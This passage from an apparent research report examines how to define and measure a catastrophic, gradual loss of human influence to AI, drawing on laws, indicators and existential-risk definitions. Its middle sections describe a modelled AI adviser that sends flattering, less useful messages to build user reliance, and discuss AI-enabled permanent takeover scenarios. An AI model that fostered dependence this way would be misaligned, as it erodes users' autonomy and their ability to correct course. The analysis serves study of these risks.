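|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois and the July FRONTIER Act | Yes, a single one | No | Only within one incident | Yes |
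| EU "serious incident" | Yes | Yes, breaches of rights | Hardly; it concerns one system | No number |
| EU "systemic risk" | No | Yes | Hardly; each developer assesses its own | No |
| OECD "AI incident" | A series of events is enough | Yes | Yes | No |

A slow loss cannot satisfy the laws that set a definite number, and the definitions that might include it don't set one, so neither group provides a ready-made threshold for slow losses.

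### The case for counting only events

The main advantage of rules about single incidents is that they are hard to stretch, because deaths and financial losses are much harder to invent than gradual harms. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), violating a federal order to restrict a model under the July bill could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. If an official could issue such an order by declaring that a model was reducing human influence or harming public knowledge, a government could shut down a model that criticised it. This would be especially dangerous if the government was one of the institutions that had stopped depending on its citizens.

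Such rules also tell companies in advance what they have to do. One of Obernolte's arguments for his bill is that it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California similarly wants its definitions of models and developers to be simple, to let developers know early whether the law applies to them, and to be verifiable by outsiders. No published measure of human influence would come close to meeting all three conditions.

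Incidents also help get rules passed and enforced. They leave evidence, such as system logs and bank records, that can connect a harm to one company. They also get politicians' attention. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to the US Senate asking for binding safety standards, and their letter began with that summer's wave of AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. A campaign about slow losses would have had no comparable incidents to cite.

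These are good reasons to require an incident before punishing a company or seizing control of its model, but much weaker reasons to require one before collecting data or starting an inquiry, where a mistake does less harm. The state laws mostly penalize failing to publish, report or follow a plan, not causing a catastrophe. Legislators could therefore require large developers and public agencies to disclose how many decisions AI makes and how often people overturn them, without saying that any level is catastrophic. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Its argument is about the existing frontier laws, but it seems at least as good for slow losses, which nobody yet knows how to regulate in detail.

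Some narrower changes would help with particular obstacles. A law could add up similar losses over, say, twelve months, which would probably cover the thousand thefts if they were close enough together. One law can also contain both an event-based definition and a broader one, as the AI Act does. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticises SB 53 for not addressing automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement. A duty to test for this bias would at least concern the people who use a model as well as the model.

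Rules can cover harms that happen slowly. Governments and researchers already have thresholds for famine, democratic decline and global warming, none of which has to happen in a single incident. But to set each threshold, someone first had to decide what to measure, such as deaths from hunger or degrees of warming. Nobody has yet done this for human influence and epistemic health in a way that a legislature could adopt.

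## Choosing what to measure: human influence and epistemic health

Human influence is harder to measure than hunger or temperature, because its most visible signs, such as elections and signatures, can remain after it is gone. Formal authority is the right to decide, while effective influence is how much the result would have changed if people had wanted something else. A mayor who signs every planning decision that the city's AI system drafts has full formal authority but almost no effective influence. Dockworkers who could close a port by striking have no formal authority over trade policy but may have considerable effective influence on it.

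*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people in a democracy could keep formal power while losing actual influence. In its example, politicians still vote on laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. Counting elections would not reveal this change. Sienicki and Sienicki put effective influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but they offer no way to calibrate it and leave open how influence is distributed among people. They are clearer that effective influence means people can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, without having to supervise every action.

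### Whether people's choices still change anything

Checking whether people get what they want isn't enough to measure their influence, because they may get it without having had any say. Checking which outcomes are still possible isn't enough either. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes this point about bystanders, people whom an AI assistant affects but does not work for. An assistant can reduce a bystander's influence while every outcome remains possible, because other people or systems now bring those outcomes about. The paper recommends measuring empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens later. This is roughly how much one could learn about the outcome by knowing what the person did.

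For example, suppose two neighbours share a garden and one of them has an AI gardener. Each season the other neighbour asks for either flowers or vegetables, equally often. If the garden always matches the request, the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If it matches three times in four, the mutual information is only about 0.19 bits, and if it matches half the time, it is zero. In all three cases, the garden grows flowers in some seasons and vegetables in others.

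For a whole country, the closest equivalent is to compare what different groups wanted with what the government did. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this in 2014 for 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Some political scientists dispute this finding. Average and rich Americans also often want the same things, which leaves fewer questions that can show whose wishes counted. Still, the method measures effective influence, and researchers could repeat it as governments delegate more. The finding also suggests that influence was very unequal before AI, which matters when choosing a baseline.

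### What the obvious indicators would miss

Labour's share of income is the easiest indicator to obtain. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of US GDP, where it has stayed for over a century. If it fell to 20%, people would have lost most of their leverage as workers, but they might still have money from investments or the state, and could still influence the economy through what they buy. The share can also stay high while influence falls, because people who spend all day carrying out an AI system's instructions still earn wages. Nor does it track political influence, since it was about 60% when most Black citizens in the American South were in practice unable to vote. Wage levels could be misleading too. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

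The share of government revenue that comes from taxing work would show how much a state still depends on its workers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and can more easily ignore their citizens. The link is loose, since Norway has a great deal of oil money and is a democracy, while many dictatorships tax wages. This indicator also wouldn't capture the replacement of police and soldiers who might have refused an order. And it can move in the opposite direction from household income, so someone who tracked only incomes could mistake a loss of influence for a success. For example, if a state taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen a generous allowance, people keep their purchasing power but become more dependent on a state that depends less on them.

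A fall in the rate at which human reviewers overturn AI decisions can mean that the AI makes fewer errors or that the reviewers catch fewer of them, so this seemingly more direct measure is ambiguous. Suppose a benefits office's system makes 10,000 decisions a month, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers reverse 150 of the errors, for an overturn rate of 1.5%. The rate falls to 0.15% if a better system makes only 20 errors and reviewers reverse 15, but also if the system stays the same and tired reviewers reverse only 15 of the 200. An auditor could distinguish these cases by planting known errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch, which would be about 75% with the better system and 7.5% with the tired reviewers.

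Overturn rates also count every decision equally. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov declared a false alarm instead of following procedure. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov's override may have prevented a nuclear war, but a single override would barely change an overturn rate.

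An office could instead count the decisions reviewed by a person who had enough time, information and authority to decide otherwise. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough. This count would still miss influence over the rules, since officials might carefully check every refusal against criteria they have no power to change. A city that reviews a random 1% of its cases, and rewrites the criteria whenever it dislikes what it finds, may have more influence than one that checks every case but can't change the criteria.

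Kulveit and colleagues propose a broader set of indicators:

| Area | Proposed indicators | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; unsupervised spending by AI; how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | AI could do most of the work while people still decide what it is for |
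| Culture | The share of popular content that people mainly create; how common and deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture spreads | People could write most articles, but on subjects that AI systems choose |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | Laws could be short and clear while citizens have no way to change them |

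Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, and only the last political indicator directly measures how much influence people have. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this problem and list how to distinguish helpful AI assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question. They would also track how much AI takes part in lobbying and other ways of turning economic power into political power.

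### An index for one person and one adviser

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, precisely defines loss of influence for a single person who relies on an AI that can only give advice. For example, someone might start asking an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so they stop checking, and a year later they follow every turn and could not work out the route alone. They still want to go to the same places, but they have lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

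In the model, the person follows the advice with probability ε in each round, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

ε(next round) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The disempowerment index is what the person could have secured at the start with no adviser, minus the average value of what they can secure now, given their present situation, their present reliance and the adviser's actual messages. The person's original goals determine both values. The index has three components:

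disempowerment = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for good advice.

Displacement is the harm the adviser has already done by steering the person into a worse position, such as a job with worse prospects. The lost guarantee is the difference between what the person could achieve alone from their current position and what they could be sure of achieving if they relied on the adviser as much as they do now and it gave the worst possible advice. The credit reflects how much better the actual advice is than the worst possible advice.

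Oberman's smallest example has a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth 0. A person acting alone always chooses the hard task, but the adviser recommends the easy one. The adviser is rewarded with the user's approval, which rises with reliance, so it can benefit from sending flattering messages that are slightly less useful but build reliance. With the example's numbers and no limit on the number of rounds, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows it about 47% of the time. The person is then guaranteed only about 0.53 per round. If each session starts from zero reliance, the adviser has no reason to build reliance in a 15-round session but does in a 16-round session.

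Now suppose the adviser always recommends the hard task, and the person follows that advice 90% of the time. The lost guarantee is 0.9 per round, but the credit for good advice is also 0.9, so the index is zero. The index therefore measures how well the person's original goals are being served, even if that depends on someone else's goodwill. The lost guarantee is better for setting a threshold on influence, because it shows how exposed the person would be if the advice turned bad.

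Calculating this index would require knowing the person's goals and what they could do unaided. The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants, loss of skill through disuse, and people who use advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who guesses from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead. Oberman says the model's guarantees apply to one relationship, not to a whole society. Adding up millions of such indices would still miss the influence people lose to AI systems they never consult, such as their bank's.

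### What Claude conversations can show

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of potential harm:

- reality distortion, where a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs
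- value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements to the AI
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

They also rated four factors that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. They found no such signs for value judgements, but their method could detect harm only if it appeared in the same conversation. About 8% of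 conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with this potential got more favourable ratings than average, so user satisfaction would be a poor measure of influence.

None of these rates measures how much influence a society has. The study's definition of disempowerment deliberately excludes people's circumstances, so a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered. Similarly, a population with no say in its government would score perfectly if everyone understood this and acted on their values within those limits. The rates also count conversations rather than people, so one case in a thousand could mean a few people who talk to Claude all day or many people who did so once. The effect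 on a society also depends on whether the distortions point the same way. If a few voters pick up unrelated false beliefs, the effects may largely cancel out, but if they all pick up the same one, it could change the result of a close election. The sample includes only people who chose to talk to Claude, not people whose loan applications an AI system rejected.

### The parts of epistemic health

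Epistemic health has at least four parts: accurate shared beliefs, the ability to correct errors, diverse sources and justified trust. Accuracy is the easiest to test, by asking a representative sample questions with known answers. But people could score well because an AI system supplies the answers, and be unable to notice if the system started making mistakes. The ability to correct errors therefore needs its own measure. Researchers could measure how long most people kept believing false claims after decisive evidence against them appeared. This would leave out undiscovered errors, so a society that had stopped finding its mistakes would produce very little data and might look healthy.

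Diversity of sources depends on where information originates, so a hundred news sites that rewrite one model's summaries count as a single source. Trust is justified when people trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones. If 60% of people trust a source that is right 95% of the time, and 60% also trust one that is right half the time, their trust doesn't help them find the truth. A survey that measures only how much people trust the news would not detect this.

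Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied how AI might reduce diversity and accuracy together. In their model, a group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes their own imperfect measurements and also consults the AI, which learns from everyone's beliefs. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their excessive confidence and passes it back. Whether the group recovers depends on

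(number of people) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI).

If this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth, but if it is more than 1, the group becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 people, the product reaches 1 when both trust levels are only 0.1, on a scale where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. But people may give each person's opinion less weight in a larger group, so the product does not necessarily exceed 1 in very large groups.

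Qiu and colleagues then looked for a loss of diversity in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related those concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer model version, as expected if models trained on recent users' beliefs were reinforcing them. But when they analysed the heaviest users, they found a statistically significant fall on only two of six measures. They call the evidence preliminary because other changes could have affected the trends.

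The study also measured what people wrote about, not whether their beliefs were true. Even in the model, falling diversity is ambiguous, because diversity also falls when people converge on the truth. A threshold based only on diversity of belief could count a successful public health campaign as a step towards catastrophe, so it would also need a measure of accuracy or error correction.

### Who has lost influence

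An average can stay level while some people lose nearly all their influence. Labour's share of income counts a chief executive's salary together with a cleaner's wages, so it could stay at 60% even if most of the pay went to a few thousand people who direct AI systems. Averaging across areas of life causes a similar problem. If people gained control over their shopping and entertainment but lost it over laws and wars, whether their overall influence had fallen would depend on how much weight each area got.

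Average influence can stay the same while many people lose most of theirs. Suppose each person's influence could be measured perfectly on a scale from 0 to 1, and everyone in a country of 10 million scored 0.5. If AI then raised 5 million people to 0.9 and reduced the other 5 million to 0.1, the average would still be 0.5. A rule could avoid this problem by setting a minimum score and counting the people below it, separately for each social group and kind of decision. With a minimum of 0.2, the share of people below it would rise from zero to half.

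## How much must be lost: definitions by value, expected value and potential

Even if we could measure human influence perfectly, we would not know how far it could fall before the loss became a catastrophe. Losing half of that influence might ruin humanity's future or barely change it. Philosophers usually ask how much of what the future could have been worth has been lost. The fullest treatment is *Concepts of existential catastrophe* by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. She takes premature human extinction as her benchmark, assumes it would be enormously bad, and looks for a definition that covers anything about as bad or worse.

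### Value that people actually lose

On the simplest definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value against what would have happened if humanity had immediately and painlessly died out, which avoids having to define a world of zero value. If all of history would be worth 120 with a future and 20 if everyone died today, the future is worth 100.

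Nobody could apply this definition at the time. Suppose a government uses AI to take over the world, and its rule looks permanent. Most people would call that an existential catastrophe, but they would be wrong if rebels overthrew the government forty years later. A gradual loss of human influence has the same problem. An observer in 2060 could say that a catastrophe had probably happened, but could not be certain.

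The definition can also count trivial acts as existential catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who is born later, and the act would qualify if one of those people founded a permanent dictatorship a century later. Counting only the harm within the event itself, such as the deaths in a tsunami, would exclude such acts. Greaves rejects this fix because most of the harm from extinction or permanent tyranny comes afterwards. It would also exclude many slow losses to AI, which might hurt hardly anyone while they were happening.

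### Expected value

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. If the future has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, its expected value is 80. An event that cuts the 80% chance to 8% immediately destroys nine tenths of the expected value, even though nobody yet knows how the future will turn out.

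Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted a definition that could handle a world dictatorship from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so it is unclear whether the takeover counts as a catastrophe while any chance of escape remains. On the expected-value definition, the takeover is a catastrophe immediately. If the chance of escape later disappears, most of the remaining expected value is lost, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord count as another catastrophe. If people do escape, they call it an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves expected value much higher than before.

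Greaves works out several versions of this idea, and one of them compares two dates instead of examining an event. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂ if

EV(t₁) − EV(t₂) > α × [EV(t₁) − EV(extinction at t₁)].

Here EV means expected value, the bracket is the value of humanity's future as it stood at t₁, and α (alpha) is the fraction of that value that people must lose. If the future is worth 100, as in the example, and α is 50%, a loss of more than 50 qualifies. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable, and thinks the vagueness is desirable because the concept is vague. Other writers seem closer to the higher figure. Ord, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, says that "very little remains" of humanity's potential after the catastrophe, and Forethought's *Better Futures* describes a near-total loss of value.

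### Whose probabilities count

An expected value depends on probabilities, and Greaves considers two kinds. An evidential probability is how likely something is on the evidence a person has at a given time. An objective chance is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on anyone's evidence, like a coin's chance of landing heads. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the chance of whatever actually happens is always 1 at the level of particles, which would make the definition useless. She therefore looks to chances in higher-level theories, such as those about people and politics. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy estimated the chance of nuclear war as between one in three and even, and that estimate could have been correct as a higher-level chance even if physics is deterministic.

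Her case "Secret lock-in" shows why the choice matters. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime's AI technology has made it permanent, and only the inner circle knows this. The objective chance of recovery collapses at the takeover, but the evidence people have may never justify despair. If proof leaks out thirty years later, they will lower their estimate of the future's value then, even though the catastrophe happened at the takeover.

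With evidential probabilities, one has to distinguish what the leak would cause from what it would reveal. Conditioning on the discovery of proof makes the future look bleak, because proof is good evidence that the regime is permanent. The discovery itself then counts as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what finding the proof would cause, a method called counterfactual imaging. Finding it does not make the regime any stronger, so the discovery does little or no damage. She admits that the verdict from conditioning might do no practical harm. For slow losses, though, that verdict would be misleading, because an audit in 2045 that revealed courts could no longer work without AI would not have caused the loss.

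Evidential probabilities also have difficulty with events that people already know about. If a takeover happened in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it, so taking it into account again changes nothing. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened. This works well for a takeover, but a slow loss may have no clear "before", since people learn about each small step as it happens.

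She still leans towards evidential probabilities, because anyone who uses objective chances has to say which theory those chances come from. An economist's model and a political scientist's model could give the same society different chances of recovering its influence. But for a slow decline, objective chances seem better, because the definition that uses them needs only two dates and no event. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a co-author suggested imagining the probabilities that a well-informed but not perfectly informed outsider would assign. In practice, that would probably mean a panel of experts, whose estimates could be wrong in the same way as everyone else's.

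### Why "potential" turns into expected value

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by lost potential instead of lost expected value. One could take humanity's potential to be the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a world dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not dropped. Yet the takeover is surely a catastrophe, because it has made a good future very unlikely. Perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since a freak quantum fluctuation could restore even an extinct humanity. One could reply that only realistic possibilities count, but that already brings probabilities into the definition.

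A more modest reading of potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives as one option. Greaves objects that many of the catastrophes people worry about are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy. Suppose that, after gradual disempowerment, people could take back control from AI systems if every large country acted together, but there is only a 2% chance that they ever will. The best-policy reading implies that they have lost little, even though they have lost nearly all the expected value that depended on their being in control. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that it is less confusing to say so.

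If nobody expects people to use their power to change course, an expected-value definition counts most of that power's value as already lost. This conflicts with the distinction that Convergence Analysis draws between losing potential and keeping it without ever using it well. Counting the loss this early seems right for a rule meant to warn people, although it makes the verdict depend on a forecast of what they will choose.

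The definition also requires an estimate of what the future is worth now, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out, and a small chance of something wonderful can dominate that estimate. Suppose the future has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 1,000. Its expected value is about 11. If something rules out the wonderful future and leaves the ordinary one certain, expected value falls to 1, a loss of 91%, although the most likely future is unchanged. A participant in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* doubted that this should count as a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom had such cases in mind, because much of the future's expected value may come from a small chance of settling the galaxy. Someone who cares mainly about people keeping a say in their own affairs may find this reply unconvincing.

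### A decline of 5% a year

Greaves does not apply her definition to a steady decline, so the following calculation is an illustration and not hers. Suppose that the expected value of humanity's future, measured above what extinction would leave, falls by 5% a year. No single year comes near either value of α. After 14 years, however, half of it has gone, and after 45 years 90% has gone. Other rates give very different periods:

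| Fall each year | Years until half has gone | Years until 90% has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 |

An official who compared each year only with the year before would not declare a catastrophe at any of these rates. With α at 50%, an official who compared values ten years apart would declare one at a loss of 20% a year but not at 5%, because a loss of 5% a year adds up to only 40% over ten years.

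The definition therefore identifies a period rather than a date, and whether a catastrophe has occurred depends on the period's length. If α is 50%, the years from 2030 to 2044 might qualify, but so would 2033 to 2047. The first 42 years of the decline would contain three consecutive catastrophes, each removing about half of what was left. If α is 90%, those 42 years would contain none, because the total loss would be only 88%.

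A rule could avoid this by fixing the starting date and declaring a catastrophe once expected value had halved since then. This gives a single answer, but the answer depends on the starting date. If the decline had begun ten years before that date, the threshold would be reached after 24 years of decline instead of 14, when 71% of the original expected value had been lost.

A steady decline in expected value also can't be known in advance, because an expected value already takes account of whatever is likely to happen. If people knew in 2030 that it would be 5% lower in 2031, the 2030 figure should already have been lower. A real decline has to come from things going badly that might have gone well. For example, suppose the future is worth 1 if people keep their influence and 0 if they don't, and there is an 80% chance that they will. This year there is a one-in-six chance of a reform that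 would secure their influence for good. If the reform fails, the chance that they keep their influence drops to 76%, a 5% fall in expected value. If each later failure also lowers expected value by 5%, there is about a one-in-three chance of 14 years passing without a reform.

If no reform was ever possible and everyone could foresee the outcome, expected value would drop all at once when that outcome became unavoidable, however slowly influence then declined. A panel that expects its own estimate to fall every year has therefore set its current estimate too high.

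### Losses below the cut-off

Any value of α also excludes large losses below it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines governments deciding whether to form a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of terrorists wiping out humanity but make the future permanently 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophes would choose the world government and lose 4 in expected value. The essay proposes that people concerned with the long-term future pay attention to any event where the decisions at stake could change expected value by 0.1%. A society losing 5% a year would lose 0.1% in about a week, so 0.1% works as a threshold for attention but is too low to define catastrophe.

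The cut-off would matter less if few possible futures had middling value. One reply to *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, calls it plausible that most lasting changes away from the best outcomes leave a future less than 10% as good. Even then, the chance of an excellent future could fall in small steps, so someone would still have to choose α.

### Whether a future run by AI successors is a loss

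All these calculations assume some view of what makes a future valuable. People disagree especially sharply about futures in which AI replaces humanity. Greaves does not count replacement as a catastrophe in itself, provided the successors are intelligent and can feel. Even AI that could not feel might be acceptable if it created many other beings with good lives. Ord similarly wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people create, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes.

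Some people want AI to take over. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told a reporter for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, replied that people with such views were playing dice with humanity's future. Someone who agrees with Sutton might see a fall in human influence as no more of a loss than parents handing a business to their children. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead counts it as a failure of control if a movement persuades humanity to let AI set its goals.

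Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, describes a case that should trouble people who judge a future only by how well its inhabitants do. Someone copies the mind of a religious extremist onto a computer, and the copies multiply, become superintelligent and destroy humanity. They then settle the cosmos and live happily. On Bostrom's definition this may not be an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and fulfilled its potential. Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as people alive now or any future population we care about. That makes the extremists' takeover an existential catastrophe, as expected, but only by appealing to the values in dispute.

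Uncertainty about AI minds makes the verdict even less stable. Suppose someone values only welfare, and people die out and leave behind AI systems that have a 50% chance of being able to feel. If the systems that can feel have lives as good as the human lives they replaced, the expected loss is 50%, which is exactly at the threshold for the lower value of α. A slightly different estimate of the chance that the systems can feel would change the verdict.

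### Whether the definitions favour one ideal

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the standard definitions of existential risk depend on a contested ideal, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the view that people should move beyond human biology, the view that more happy lives are always better, and a strong priority for the distant future. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology and extinction in a nuclear war would both be existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find it strange to treat the two as equivalent.

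Leaving "value" undefined makes the expected-value definition look more neutral, but they do not think it solves the problem. Readers can at least see Bostrom's commitments and reject them, whereas abstract wording may hide a researcher's values even from the researcher. They also ask how severe the loss must be and how likely it must be to be permanent. Choosing a number for α would settle the severity, but Greaves offers two and gives no reason to prefer either.

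Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about. A participant in the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* objected that proof of Jesus being a hoax might then be an existential catastrophe for Christians. One of the two authors explained that they had specified objective probabilities so that a discovery would not itself be the catastrophe, but had deliberately left value subjective. Another participant suspected that the definition relied on something close to utilitarianism. One of the authors replied that the verdict does depend on a person's moral framework, which seemed appropriate, but that the definition is not tied to any particular one. Greaves adds that the concept is useful even to people who don't think extinction would be very bad, since many of them would still dread a permanent dictatorship, but that they would need a different benchmark.

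Catastrophe can also be defined without mentioning value at all. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) does this for its own purposes by counting any near-future event that would drastically reduce the future population. That definition would exclude a world of ten billion people who live comfortably but have no say in anything. Sienicki and Sienicki come closer to what a rule about influence needs, because they treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and collapse instead of placing all three on one scale of damage. A researcher could then establish that people had lost their influence without first agreeing how bad that was, though someone would still have to decide this before calling the loss a catastrophe.

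Cremer and Kemp seem right that the definitions cannot give a verdict until someone supplies the values. This is a good reason to state the values openly, but not much of a reason to give up expected value, which works with many different ones. They want researchers to separate risks that look serious on a wide range of values from those that look serious only on one idea of human potential. Two possible futures show how far the verdicts differ:

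| What someone values most | People live comfortably but decide nothing | People die out and conscious AI systems flourish |
|---|---|---|
| The welfare of every being that can feel | Little loss, unless a much larger or happier future was likely | Little loss, possibly a gain |
| People governing themselves | Nearly everything lost | Everything lost |
| The survival of human beings | Little loss | Everything lost |
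| Technological progress and expansion | Large loss if progress stops | Little loss |

Most people probably value several of these things at once. Suppose someone thinks that 60% of the future's value depends on people governing themselves and 40% on their living comfortably. A permanent but comfortable dependency on AI would destroy 60% of that value, which is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. If the weights were reversed, the loss would be 40%, which is not a catastrophe at either threshold. A body judging such a case could publish both the weights and α so that anyone who disagreed could redo the calculation.

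## When a loss counts as permanent: irreversibility, lock-in and the ability to correct course

Publishing α and the weights would settle how large a loss has to be, but not how long it has to last. If people lose most of their say for five years and then win it back, they have had a bad five years, not an existential catastrophe. Writers on slow-onset risks variously describe a lasting loss as irreversible, as locked in, or as one that people can no longer correct. These are three different tests:

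- **Irreversibility:** there is no realistic way back to the earlier state within a stated time and cost.
- **Lock-in:** the new state keeps itself in place for a very long time against attempts to change it.
- **Loss of the ability to correct course:** people can no longer notice that an arrangement is bad, decide to change it and carry the change out.

A loss can meet any one of these three criteria without meeting the other two. Suppose a government has an AI system summarise fifty years of handwritten court records and then shreds the originals, but the summaries turn out to be unreliable. The loss is irreversible because nobody can recover the records. But the shredding policy isn't locked in, and people can still correct course if, for example, a newspaper reports the errors and parliament bans shredding the following year.

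Driving on the left in Britain is locked in, because a driver who switched sides alone would soon crash. It is still reversible, as Sweden showed when it moved its traffic from the left to the right overnight in 1967. Swedish voters had rejected the change by a large majority in 1955, but parliament later made it anyway, so Sweden had also kept its ability to correct course.

Suppose an island council hands its budget to a contractor's AI system, and the only two officials who understood the accounts retire. Money meant for sea defences starts going elsewhere, and nobody on the council can tell, so the council has lost the ability to correct course. But the contract ends in eighteen months with no right of renewal, and the national auditor could then restore the old budget in a few weeks, so the loss is neither locked in nor irreversible.

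When humans lose influence, the ability to correct course matters most, because it is part of what they have lost and they would need it to get the rest back.

### Irreversible for whom, by when and at what cost

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include using military force and releasing code that copies itself. This definition makes irreversibility a matter of degree, which seems right. Shu and Wei would give AI systems no authority over irreversible decisions, but that rule would not stop a slow loss, because each step, such as automating one more type of loan application, may be easy to reverse.

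Anyone who calls a change irreversible should also say over what period and who would be trying to reverse it. Suppose a city wants to replace its automated benefits system with 400 trained caseworkers and has none left. The local college can train 100 a year, so the city could not switch back within two years but could within five. If the national government lent it 300 experienced caseworkers, it could switch back in one. At $80,000 each, the 400 caseworkers would cost the city $32 million a year, which it might be able to afford only by closing its libraries. Whether switching back is still realistic on those terms is partly a political judgement.

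Whether a loss is irreversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. For example, a minister may be able to easily reverse an arrangement that benefit claimants cannot. For humanity as a whole, the relevant actor might be a coalition of governments that has never acted together.

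Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring the influence they lost. They add that the passage of time alone does not prove a loss is permanent. If people have not regained their influence by 2080, they say, an assessor should report only that, and should call the loss irreversible only with evidence of what removed the means of recovery. Such evidence might be that the training colleges have closed, or that any change needs approval from the systems it would replace.

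### A threshold that nobody has measured

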